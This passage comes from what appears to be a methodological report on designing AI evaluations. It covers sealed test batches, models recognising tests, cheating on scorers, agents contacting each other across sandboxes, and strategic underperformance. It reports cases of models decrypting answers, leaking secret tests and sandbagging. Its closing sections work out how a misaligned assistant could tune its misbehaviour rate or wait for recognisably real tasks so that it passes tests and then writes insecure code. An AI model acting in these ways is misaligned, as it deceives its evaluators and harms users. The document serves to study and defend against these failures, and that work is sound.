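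The size of the pool can be a misleading guide to how much of the next test is still secret. Suppose each test uses 60 items from a pool of 600. If every item is equally likely to appear, five earlier tests reveal an average of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the items on the next one. If the selection rule keeps drawing from the same 150 informative items, they reveal 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, even though the other 450 items stay secret.

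Choosing randomly among the most informative items, as in ATLAS, helps less when one developer submits many variants and can log every question. Even if each variant got 60 items drawn at random from the full pool of 600, 27 variants would reveal about 94% of the pool to that developer. Giving all 27 the same 60 items would reveal only 10%, but it would bring back the selection effect. An evaluator can therefore use one small set for all the developer's variants and keep a separate set for the final measurement.

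### A sealed final batch

The evaluator can therefore divide the secret items at random into an exploration set and a sealed set before the first run. During exploration, the developer can try as many variants as needed, and the evaluator can stop early, choose items adaptively or repair a faulty tool. The developer then submits one final version, and the evaluator commits to a method of analysis before running that version once on every sealed item. Only the score from this final run counts as the result.

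Kaggle already does something similar. In the competition that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 test examples determined the public leaderboard and another 8,400 determined the final ranking. But using the final set to pick a winner from 200 teams brings back some of the selection effect, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy would need more data.

Sealing items makes the final score less precise. Suppose an evaluator has 400 secret items and can either use all of them throughout or explore with 300 and seal 100. For equally good variants with a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the typical errors in the score of the chosen variant are:

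| Variants tried | Average excess, 400 reused items | Typical error, 400 reused items | Typical error, 100 sealed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 27 | 5.0 points | 5.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 6.9 points | 5.0 points |

Sealing a quarter of the items is therefore less accurate when the developer has tried only a few variants. It becomes equally accurate at about 27 variants, or more if the variants make similar mistakes. It also makes the best variant slightly harder to find, because the developer explores with 300 items instead of 400. The more important advantage of sealing is that the evaluator knows the margin of error, plus or minus 10 points here, without knowing how many variants the developer tried or how.

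The sealed items are no longer secret once the final version has run on the developer's servers. They can join the exploration set for the next release, but the next final score needs a new batch. Each release therefore requires about 96 new items for a margin of 10 points, or about 384 for a margin of 5 points. At PaperBench's average of $475 a run, the smaller batch would cost about $46,000, in addition to the work of writing the items.

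A developer whose model misses a target may want to improve it and try again. If the evaluator runs the model on its own machines and reports only "pass" or "fail", the same sealed batch can be reused for several attempts. As with the Ladder, the developer can learn very little from these results, because it tries again only after a "fail". Keeping the total false positive rate at or below 5% over five attempts requires a rate of 1% for each. Showing that a model solves more than half of a class of tasks, when its true rate is 60%, then takes about 249 items instead of the 153 needed for a single attempt. Using a separate sealed batch for each of the five attempts would take 765 items.

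The evaluator can also run the sealed batch as a group sequential test and save any unused items for the next release, as long as the evaluator fixes the plan before opening the batch and the developer sees no interim results.

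## Models that behave differently when they are tested

A sealed batch of items protects a score from tuning by the developer, but the model may still behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. It may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour. It may also try to get a high score without doing the task, for example by looking for the expected answer in the test files. Runs may also influence one another, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

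A language model usually starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so it has to recognise the test anew each time. Recognition therefore tends to shift the whole score by a steady amount, an error that more runs do not reduce. If information passes between runs, the score can drift as the test goes on, and the margin of error will be too narrow.

### How often models recognise a test

The simplest measurement is to count how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in September 2025 for an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. The training rewarded success on capability tasks and included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Even so, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

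That share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started mentioning alignment tests everywhere. A later OpenAI analysis, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), found that a broader behavior, reasoning about graders, rewards and monitoring, increased on both kinds of test. The increase also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

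Counting a model's statements about being tested misses any recognition it doesn't write down. In one alignment test, the model records safety readings above a permitted limit and might falsify the log. Reasoning about graders appeared in 54.9% of runs late in the experimental training but in only 2.7% with the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the released model has better motives or has just stopped writing this reasoning down.

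Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. The system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives the share of audit transcripts in which a judge linked such a sign to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts this share at 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, cheema notes, so readers can't use the 43% to correct the audit's results. The true share may also be higher. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

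Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Comparing rates between studies is risky, though. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use. The choice of model used to produce the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change the ranking. A prompt that drew out the ability well in one model could give results near chance in another.

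### What the model thinks the test measures

Recognising a test does not distort a model's score if the model behaves the same way regardless. Researchers can check whether it does by suppressing or increasing the recognition. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when Apollo Research removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when Apollo increased that awareness. An online discussion started by Ivanov quotes a similar result from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one internal signal associated with tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. Both results suggest that tests make these models look safer than they are.

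OpenAI found the opposite in a more direct comparison. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether six models respect warnings they come across during long tasks, and compared the results with similar decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of ordinary runs.

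The result depended heavily on what a model took the test to be measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. An experiment supports the view that this interpretation affected the result. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised its success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the test and real cases were only approximately matched, so differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap between the two.

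An evaluator who adjusts a test between rounds could easily cause such a shift. Suppose a small change in wording moves 20% of attempts from the wrong guess to the right one. If the guess causes the whole difference between 22.8% and 61.3%, the success rate rises by about 8 points with no change in the model's ability.

A single line in the prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This fits the OpenAI experiment reasonably well, because the added line also hints at the objective. The evidence comes from a couple of days' work testing one line in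 one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Evaluators can build the same comparison into their own tests by adding the extra line to a random half of the runs. A batch test needs about 31 runs in each half to detect a fall from 34% to 7% with 80% power, and about 2,400 in each half to detect a fall from 57% to 53%. At $475 a run, detecting even the larger fall would cost about $29,000. A sequential test is a good choice because the evaluator doesn't know the size of the effect beforehand.

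No standard correction for this behavior is likely to work for every model. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a study of ten mostly older or smaller models that had to follow rules in everyday dilemmas. The models followed the rules more often when a cue suggested they were being monitored, but the average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

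### Replaying ordinary conversations

A developer can avoid many of the signs of a test by building the test from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. The models judged these simulations to be tests about as often as they did real conversations, and much less often than traditional tests.

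The method then predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, in 20 categories. Among the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from the previous model, it predicted the direction of change correctly for 92%, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts covering the same categories. Its predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but overall they were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst prediction was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses instead of the predicted 1.7. This error arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

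Such rare behaviour also makes the method impractical for expensive agent tests. If the behaviour appears in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, an evaluator needs about 8,500 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator can afford that many single chat responses, but 8,500 agent runs at PaperBench's price would cost about $4 million.

Agents add a further difficulty, because the simulation also has to supply the output of their tools. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), which Infobae summarises, that inconsistent output can reveal the situation to be artificial. An environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a comparison with ordinary use has to be repeated for each new model. According to the same account, fixed tests are still useful alongside monitoring and adversarial audits, because they help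 developers compare models and notice when one gets worse.

### Three time horizons for one model

A model can also raise its score without doing the task, whether or not it behaves differently outside tests. METR found this in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed part of a secret set of tests, and in another task it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had evaluated in the same agent software.

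The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model cannot solve the task honestly, which nobody has tested. Excluding those runs removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures the ability to beat the scorer. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and all three count any undetected cheating as success.

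If a model solves 40 of 100 runs honestly, cheats in 20 and fails 40, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded and 60% if cheating counts as success. Running it 10,000 times with the same proportions would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which scoring rule to use. A sequential test of 40% against 60% would usually stop early under either the first or the last rule, but with opposite verdicts, so an evaluator who sees the results before choosing a rule can decide which verdict to report.

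It is better to close the loophole and rerun the item. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. Anthropic's correction to the model's system card lists 11 answers that a multi-agent configuration reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 items. Eight of the new answers were correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

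Anthropic found three more such answers from the best single-agent configuration and marked them wrong. If these were like the other 11, the model could have solved about two of them without cheating. The difference is tiny here, but if cheating were frequent in a test of dangerous abilities, marking every such answer wrong could hide a real ability.

The rate of cheating also depends on the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the security company Gray Swan's results for 25 scenarios, in which rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both had a rate of 4.1%, but on the benchmark that peralice used, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%.

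In an Anthropic study from August 2026, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. This version was no worse than the regular model on alignment tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. But when the prompt said it would receive a grade and the environment contained an obvious grader, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

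### Contact between runs

An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. When runs influence one another like this, the usual standard error is too small. If every pair of runs has the same correlation r between their results, n runs carry as much information about the success rate as

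effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent runs. This is the formula behind the earlier example of ten items with ten runs each, where the correlation between runs of the same item was 0.64 and 100 runs were worth about 15. For 1,200 runs and a success rate of 50%, it gives:

| Assumed correlation r | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | ± 3 points |
| 0.001 | 546 | ± 4 points |
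| 0.01 | 92 | ± 10 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | ± 31 points |

Even a weak correlation between runs matters in a test of 1,200 runs, because each run is correlated with 1,199 others. The effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two runs, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds.

These correlations are assumptions. The amount of contact between agents does not determine r, because agents can exchange many messages that have no effect on whether they succeed. An evaluator can't infer r from the results of a single connected group either, because if a shared influence raises every agent's success rate from 40% to 60%, the evaluator sees only that 60% succeeded.

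Dividing the runs into groups with no contact between them solves much of the problem. With 60 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,200 runs give as much information as 1,200/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 414, independent runs. The evaluator can also estimate the correlation, r, because it makes success rates vary more between groups than chance would explain.

The formula covers only random error. If agents pass each other answers, their scores also rise, and a larger effective sample would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated rate.

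Runs can also affect later runs without any messages. In its BrowseComp study, Anthropic describes a new form of contamination between agents, in which some commercial websites turn each agent's search queries into permanent public pages that other agents may find days later. Separate sandboxes don't prevent this if all the agents can use the web.

### Guarantees when the success rate changes

A model's success rate can change during a test even if its developer leaves the model alone. The provider may replace the model under the same name, traces of earlier runs may accumulate, or the evaluator may alter a prompt or a tool. Some statistical guarantees still hold, but they cover less than one might expect.

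The earlier e-process for a 20% limit keeps its error guarantee even if the chance of success varies from run to run, as long as it never exceeds 20%. If the bettor's wealth reaches 10, the evaluator can conclude at the 10% level that the chance was above 20% in at least one run.

That conclusion doesn't identify the run, and it places no limit on the success rate in later use. A model that solves half of the first 20 tasks and hardly any afterwards will usually produce enough evidence for a correct rejection, but that rejection is a poor guide to how the model performs now.

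Early failures can also delay the detection of a later improvement. If the true rate is 10%, the bettor's log wealth falls by about 0.33 per run, so almost nothing is left after 50 runs. If the rate then jumps to 50%, the bettor needs more than 80 further runs on average to reach a wealth of 10, while one who started fresh then would need about 13.

Testing in rounds can avoid most of this delay. Suppose the evaluator plans three rounds and reserves a third of the starting money for each. The total is still an e-process, because unstaked money stays constant. If the rate jumps to 50% at the start of the third round, the third reserved for that round has to grow thirtyfold, which takes fewer than 20 runs on average.

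Hidden influences shared by all the runs need more care. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, the success rate might average 20% over many tests but be much higher in some, such as when a shortcut is circulating among the agents. If the shared rate follows a beta distribution, it exceeds 34% in about 14% of tests. In those tests the wealth tends to grow and will eventually reach 10. The evaluator would be right to conclude that the rate in such a test was above 20%. But they would wrongly conclude that the average over all tests is above 20% in more than the nominal 10% of tests.

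A batch average also may not match the success rate in later use. If the rate is 10% in the first 50 of 100 runs and 50% from then on, the average will be about 30%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 39%, but users of the model will see a rate of 50%. The average is still a sound estimate of the average rate during the test. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the observed share of successes in 100 runs is within 13.6 percentage points of the average chance of success at least 95% of the time, even if the chance changes from run to run in response to earlier results.

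An evaluator can apply test results to later use only by assuming that later use resembles the test, whichever design they choose. An SPRT may make this problem worse in this example. With a rate of 10%, the test of 20% against 50% takes about 7 runs on average, so it will almost always end in favour of 20% long before the improvement.

### One batch or several rounds

Running all the evaluations in a single batch leaves less time for conditions to change. In the earlier example of 60 runs, a single batch finishes in half a day, while three rounds can take three days. In half a day, the provider is less likely to replace the model, and traces left on public websites have less time to reach other runs. Simultaneous runs can still communicate directly, so they still need to be isolated from each other.

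Successive rounds let the evaluator find a fault before it spoils the whole test. If an exploitable scorer makes the first round useless, the evaluator loses 20 runs instead of all 60. When a fault found after a batch affects only a few identifiable items, the evaluator can rerun just those, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. Repair is harder if the fault is a message board that any agent might have used, because the evaluator may not know which results it influenced.

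Reading the logs between rounds can be more useful than looking at the scores. METR might have concluded from the scores alone that GPT-5.6 Sol was an exceptionally capable model. An evaluator can have someone who doesn't know the scores so far check the logs for faults, which makes it harder to fix only the faults that produce unwelcome results.

One batch is safer for a short, cheap test with well-checked tools. Two or three rounds are better for long agent runs in an environment that nobody has tried with the new model, and the first round can serve as the pilot recommended earlier.

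### Checks for change during a test

Like early stopping, the other checks need items in random order, so that any difference between early and late runs comes from either chance or a real change.

The cheapest check is to compare the first half of the runs with the second, but it can detect only large changes. At a success rate of about 50%, with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the smallest changes it can detect are:

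| Total runs | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 60 | 36 points |
| 100 | 28 points |
| 400 | 14 points |
| 1,200 | 8 points |

A test of 60 agent runs could therefore pass this check and still contain a drift of 20 or 30 points. The check also misses a change that reverses halfway through each half. A fully parallel batch has no early and late runs to compare, so the evaluator should compare isolated groups instead.

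Running the same few reference items at the start and at the end makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences in difficulty cancel out. With the earlier mixture of items that a model solves 90% or 10% of the time, 50 early and 50 late runs can detect a change of 17 points if they use the same items, compared with 28 points if they use different ones. The repeated runs add cost, and older items that are no longer secret are preferable because repetition is a poor use of secret ones. Items that the model always solves can't reveal an improvement.

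Reference items can also help locate the cause of a change in the success rate. If the rate rises on repeated items but not on new ones, answers or traces are probably passing between runs. If it changes on both, a new model version or a change in the test software is more likely.

Isolating runs prevents contact between them. Each run should start from a clean copy of its environment, with no shared files, accounts or memory, and with web access blocked or recorded. The evaluator should then test the isolation, because the 1,200 OpenAI agents were also supposed to be separate. For example, the evaluator can put a unique code word in one run's files and search the logs of all the other runs for it. Finding the word proves a leak, but not finding it rules out only leaks through routes the word could have taken.

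There is little evidence on how well these checks work in practice. The detectable changes above are calculated for ideal conditions and don't show how often real tests drift. The BrowseComp corrections, among the few practical examples, show that blocking leaks and repeating items can work. They also show that detection is incomplete, since Anthropic's first search missed three of the single agent's unintended solutions.

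None of the checks can detect a model that recognises every run as a test and behaves the same way throughout, because its early and late runs agree and its results on the reference items are stable, even if the isolation is perfect. Hsu and Arnesen could see the six OpenAI models' gaps of 10 to 37 points only because they had records of ordinary use for comparison, which outside evaluators seldom have. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chat conversations can partly substitute for such records, although the predictions were weaker than those from OpenAI's own data.

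## Adaptive and fixed tests when the test-taker is strategic

A model that recognises a test may also adapt its answers to the test's rules. If failing an item leads to easier ones, or a low final score leads to an outcome the model favours, its best strategy may be to fail on purpose. Economists and exam designers have studied this problem in people, and game theorists have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI systems.

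### Failing early in order to pass

Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, describe a tester who wants to learn an agent's ability, as a manager does before a promotion. The tester assigns a fixed number of tasks one after another and can choose each task in light of the earlier results. The agent knows its own type, which determines its probability θ(q) of solving each task q at full effort. On every task it also chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which the tester cannot see, and

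probability of success = a × θ(q).

The agent's only aim is to pass. Effort does not reduce its payoff, so it never slacks to save work. The tester gains 1 for passing an agent of a good type and loses 1 for passing a bad one. Before the test starts, the tester commits to a rule for choosing tasks and a rule for deciding whether the agent passes, and the agent knows both.

An agent can always fail a task on purpose, so it can steer an adaptive test towards the tasks that follow a failure. Deb and Stewart give the example of a job candidate who pretends not to know the answer to one question to avoid more damaging ones.

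Suppose an evaluator wants to pass only strong models, and expects 40 strong, 10 middling and 50 weak ones among every 100. There is time for two tasks per model, of either kind:

| Task | Strong model | Middling model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Hard yes-or-no question | 100% | 50% (guessing) | 50% (guessing) |

If every model does its best, the most accurate test starts with a practical task of a kind that weak models never solve. If the model solves it, the evaluator next asks a yes-or-no question to separate strong models from middling ones. If the model fails, it is probably weak, and the evaluator sets a second practical task. In either case, the model passes if it gets the second item right.

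A middling model that always tries has a 56% chance of passing (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8). If it fails the first task on purpose, its chance rises to 80%, because it gets another practical task instead of a question it can only guess. A strong model is certain to pass once it has solved the first task, so it has no reason to fail on purpose.

Now suppose the evaluator gives every model one practical task and one question, and passes only the models that solve both. Failing one no longer affects which other one the model gets, and it always means the model doesn't pass, so every model tries to solve both. The last column shows the number of strong models passed minus the number of other models passed, per 100 models tested.

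| Test | Strong models passing | Middling models passing | Net correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, every model tries | 99% | 56% | 34.0 |
| Adaptive, models fail when it helps them | 99% | 80% | 31.6 |
| Fixed | 90% | 40% | 32.0 |
| Adaptive with a penalty for failing first | 96% | 50% | 33.3 |

The fixed test is worse than the adaptive one with honest models and slightly better with strategic ones. The last row shows a way to remove the incentive to fail the first task deliberately while keeping the test adaptive. The evaluator passes only a randomly chosen 62.5% of the models that fail the first task and solve the second, so a middling model has a 50% chance of passing whether or not it solves the first task. But the evaluator has to know the success rates to set that percentage, while the fixed test removes the incentive whatever the rates are.

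The example is modeled on a three-task example by Deb and Stewart, in which a bad type passes 84% of the time after failing the first task and 72% after solving it. Their best test without random choices starts with a different task that good types never fail, so an agent that fails it can no longer pass the test.

Fixing the tasks removes the incentive to fail deliberately only if the pass rule ensures that an extra success never turns a pass into a fail. Deb and Stewart describe a test with three fixed tasks, the first of which every type can solve. To pass, an agent that solves the first task must solve the second and fail the third, while an agent that fails the first must fail the second and solve the third. Each of the two good types is certain to solve a different one of the later tasks, and uses the first task to choose the condition that suits it. Deliberate failure helps the tester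 here, because both good types still pass every time while the bad type's chance of passing falls from 75% under the ordinary rule to 50%.

### When trying hard is the best strategy

Deb and Stewart's main condition is group monotonicity: on every task, each good type is at least as likely to succeed as each bad type. When it holds, task q is more informative than task q′ if, for every good type i and bad type j,

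θᵢ(q)/θⱼ(q) ≥ θᵢ(q′)/θⱼ(q′) and (1 − θⱼ(q))/(1 − θᵢ(q)) ≥ (1 − θⱼ(q′))/(1 − θᵢ(q′)).

One task is more informative than another if success on it is stronger evidence of a good type and failure on it is stronger evidence of a bad one. If one kind of task is more informative than all the others and group monotonicity holds, the best test uses only that kind and passes any agent with more than a set number of successes. Full effort is then the agent's best strategy. Because earlier results never affect the next task, this test is effectively a batch design. The evaluator can still stop early once the verdict is certain (curtailment), since this doesn't change the verdict.

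With only two types of agent, group monotonicity alone ensures that the best test against honest agents is also the best against strategic ones, even if the test is adaptive. An SPRT that draws all its items from one class is also safe against a model that behaves strategically to pass, because each success moves the likelihood ratio towards the passing bound and does not affect the difficulty of the next item.

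Adaptive item selection has less protection against rewarding failure. In item response theory, a more able model has a better chance of success on every item, so group monotonicity holds if "good" means above some ability. But usually no single item is the most informative. If two items discriminate equally, success on the harder one is stronger evidence of high ability, and failure on the easier one is stronger evidence of low ability. With three or more ability levels, an adaptive test can therefore reward failure, as in the example. An evaluator can check for this before the first run by working backwards from the last item and comparing, at each ability level, the chance of passing the test after a success with the chance after a failure.

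Group monotonicity fails when a bad type is better at some task than a good type, which can easily happen with specialised abilities. Deb and Stewart prove that for any such task, in some circumstances the tester should sometimes use a less informative one. In their example, two good types solve a task 50% and 20% of the time, and a bad type solves it 40% of the time. Given how common each type is, failing the task is slight evidence that the agent is a good type. But if the tester passes agents who fail the task, every agent will fail it on purpose, and the tester will learn nothing. A less informative task is more useful if success on it is evidence of a good type.

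*Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) studies agents that can, at a cost, make themselves look better before each of two tests. European banks do this when they temporarily reduce their liquid assets before a quarterly report on one ratio and restore them afterwards. If the tester must never pass an unqualified agent, a known, fixed order with stricter thresholds is at least as good as any random order, so hiding the order gives the tester no advantage. These agents can fake strength, while Deb and Stewart's can only hide it, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a model that fails on purpose.

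### What exam-takers gain from wrong answers

Designers of computerised adaptive tests have worried about deliberate failure since at least 1993, when Howard Wainer described a strategy for tests that let people revise their answers. The test-taker answers everything wrong, receives easier and easier items, and corrects the answers at the end.

Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, worked out what happens if someone deliberately answers all 30 items of an adaptive test wrong to get easier items, then goes back and corrects the answers. High-ability test-takers always lose, because even a perfect score on easy items doesn't show how able they are. Those of lower ability gain at most 0.2 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance on an item into 55%, and they usually lose too, because one slip during the corrections puts the score below their true ability. Anyone who leaves the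 test without making the corrections could lose 8 logits or more.

A later simulation found larger gains and larger losses. *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2018) simulated a 30-item test taken by 10,000 people whose abilities had a standard deviation of 1. The first row is for honest test-takers, and the others are for people using Wainer's strategy.

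| Answers that can be revised | Average gain | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest test-takers) | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All 30 at the end | +0.13 | 0.87 |
| Up to five at the end | +0.04 | 0.37 |
| Only within the current block of 15 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Only within the current block of 5 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

With unlimited revision, deliberately answering wrong and correcting the answers later is a gamble. Inflated scores were more common than deflated ones, but most errors ranged from 4 units too low to 4 units too high. Some of the largest gains may come from the scoring, which gave every perfect paper an ability of 3.5 even if all its items were easy. Answering at random first and correcting later produced a larger average gain (0.21) than starting with deliberately wrong answers. Limiting revision to blocks of five items removed almost all of the effect.

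Results from real test-takers are also mixed. *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (1999) used simulated and live data and found that Wainer's strategy raised some scores and lowered others. Another strategy is to treat an easier next item as a sign that the last answer was wrong. *Examinee judgments of changes in item difficulty* (Wise, 1999) found a small average gain from one version and an average loss from a more general version. Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (2002) taught people to use this strategy in a live test, but scores did not improve, largely because the test-takers misjudged the items' difficulty.

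Test-takers can also exploit control over when a test ends. One strategy is to answer the required minimum number of items, continue until an item looks too hard, and then let the time run out. According to *Score Inflation due to Examinee Control of a Stopping Rule*, this raises the score by about 0.1 logits if the minimum is low and lowers it by about 0.1 logits if the minimum is high.

These gains are much smaller than the 24 percentage points in the two-task example, mainly because an exam's ability estimate counts every item and adjusts for its difficulty. Most adaptive exams also don't let test-takers revise their answers (Papanastasiou, 2001, *A 'Rearrangement Procedure' for Administering Adaptive Tests When Review Options Are Permitted*). A model normally can't revise a submitted answer either, so it can't undo a deliberate failure. The risk is greatest when early results decide which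 tasks come next but don't affect the verdict.

### Wanting to look weak

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is trying to pass. In a test of dangerous abilities, a high score may lead to restrictions or a delayed release, so a model with a stake in its own release could gain from a low score. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, then decided the test might be about its honesty and submitted the correct ones.

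A fixed batch does not protect against an AI that underperforms on every item, and in Deb and Stewart's model, neither does any other choice of tasks. Suppose a strong type solves a task 80% of the time and a weak type 40%. The strong type can lower its rate to 40% by using half its effort. It can match the weak type's rate on every other task too, so it can reproduce the weak type's results exactly, even in an adaptive test. Under any verdict rule, the strong type can therefore be judged weak at least as often as the weak type is.

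The same argument helps the evaluator when agents want to pass, because strong types can always pass at least as often as weak ones. Weak types can't copy strong ones, since an agent can lower its success rate by trying less but can't raise it above θ(q). The evaluator can therefore trust success more than failure. Kovařík and colleagues likewise note that tests of a strategic system can set a lower limit on its abilities but not an upper one.

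More runs do not remove this bias. If a model could solve half of a class of tasks but tries on only 40% of them, its success rate is 20%. An SPRT comparing 20% against 50% will then usually accept 20%, which matches the model's success rate in the test but understates its ability.

### Tests the system cannot tell from real use

Testing can still influence a strategic system that doesn't know whether a task is real. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code once released. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks only if none of the tests reveals insecure code.

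If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1% of tasks, a clean result would reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. A strategic assistant instead chooses its rate, p. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, remembers nothing between them, and values only insecure code after release, it maximises

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time, and when it does, it writes insecure code in about 10 real tasks. A clean result lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%.

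With ten times as many tests, the assistant would still pass 37% of the time, because it would misbehave a tenth as often. It would then write insecure code in only about one real task. The result also depends on what the assistant values. If it values writing secure code after release even 0.1% as much as writing insecure code, its best strategy is never to write insecure code.

This outcome depends on imperfect recall, which in game theory means that an agent can't remember whether it has been in a situation before. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), an agent with perfect recall never needs to act at random, but one with imperfect recall may. An assistant would fail its first test if it always wrote insecure code, and would gain nothing from its release if it never did.

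Clues about which tasks are real change the result in these ways:

| What the assistant can tell | Its best strategy | Chance of passing | Insecure code after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | misbehave in 0.1% of tasks | 37% | about 10 tasks |
| 90% of tests are recognisable | misbehave in 1% of the other tasks | 37% | about 100 tasks |
| 10% of real tasks are recognisable | misbehave only in those | 100% | about 1,000 tasks |
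| Every test and real task is recognisable | misbehave in every real task | 100% | 10,000 tasks |

The middle rows apply the same payoffs to the kind of clue that Kovařík and colleagues describe, which proves that a task is a test or that it is real. Recognisable real tasks weaken the evaluation more than recognisable tests do, because the assistant can behave well until it is certain that a task is real. With 1,000 tests, one recognisable real task in a thousand is enough to make this waiting strategy optimal. The evaluator then learns nothing from the tests, even if it adds more. Realistic tests are therefore not enough if real use contains things that no test can imitate.

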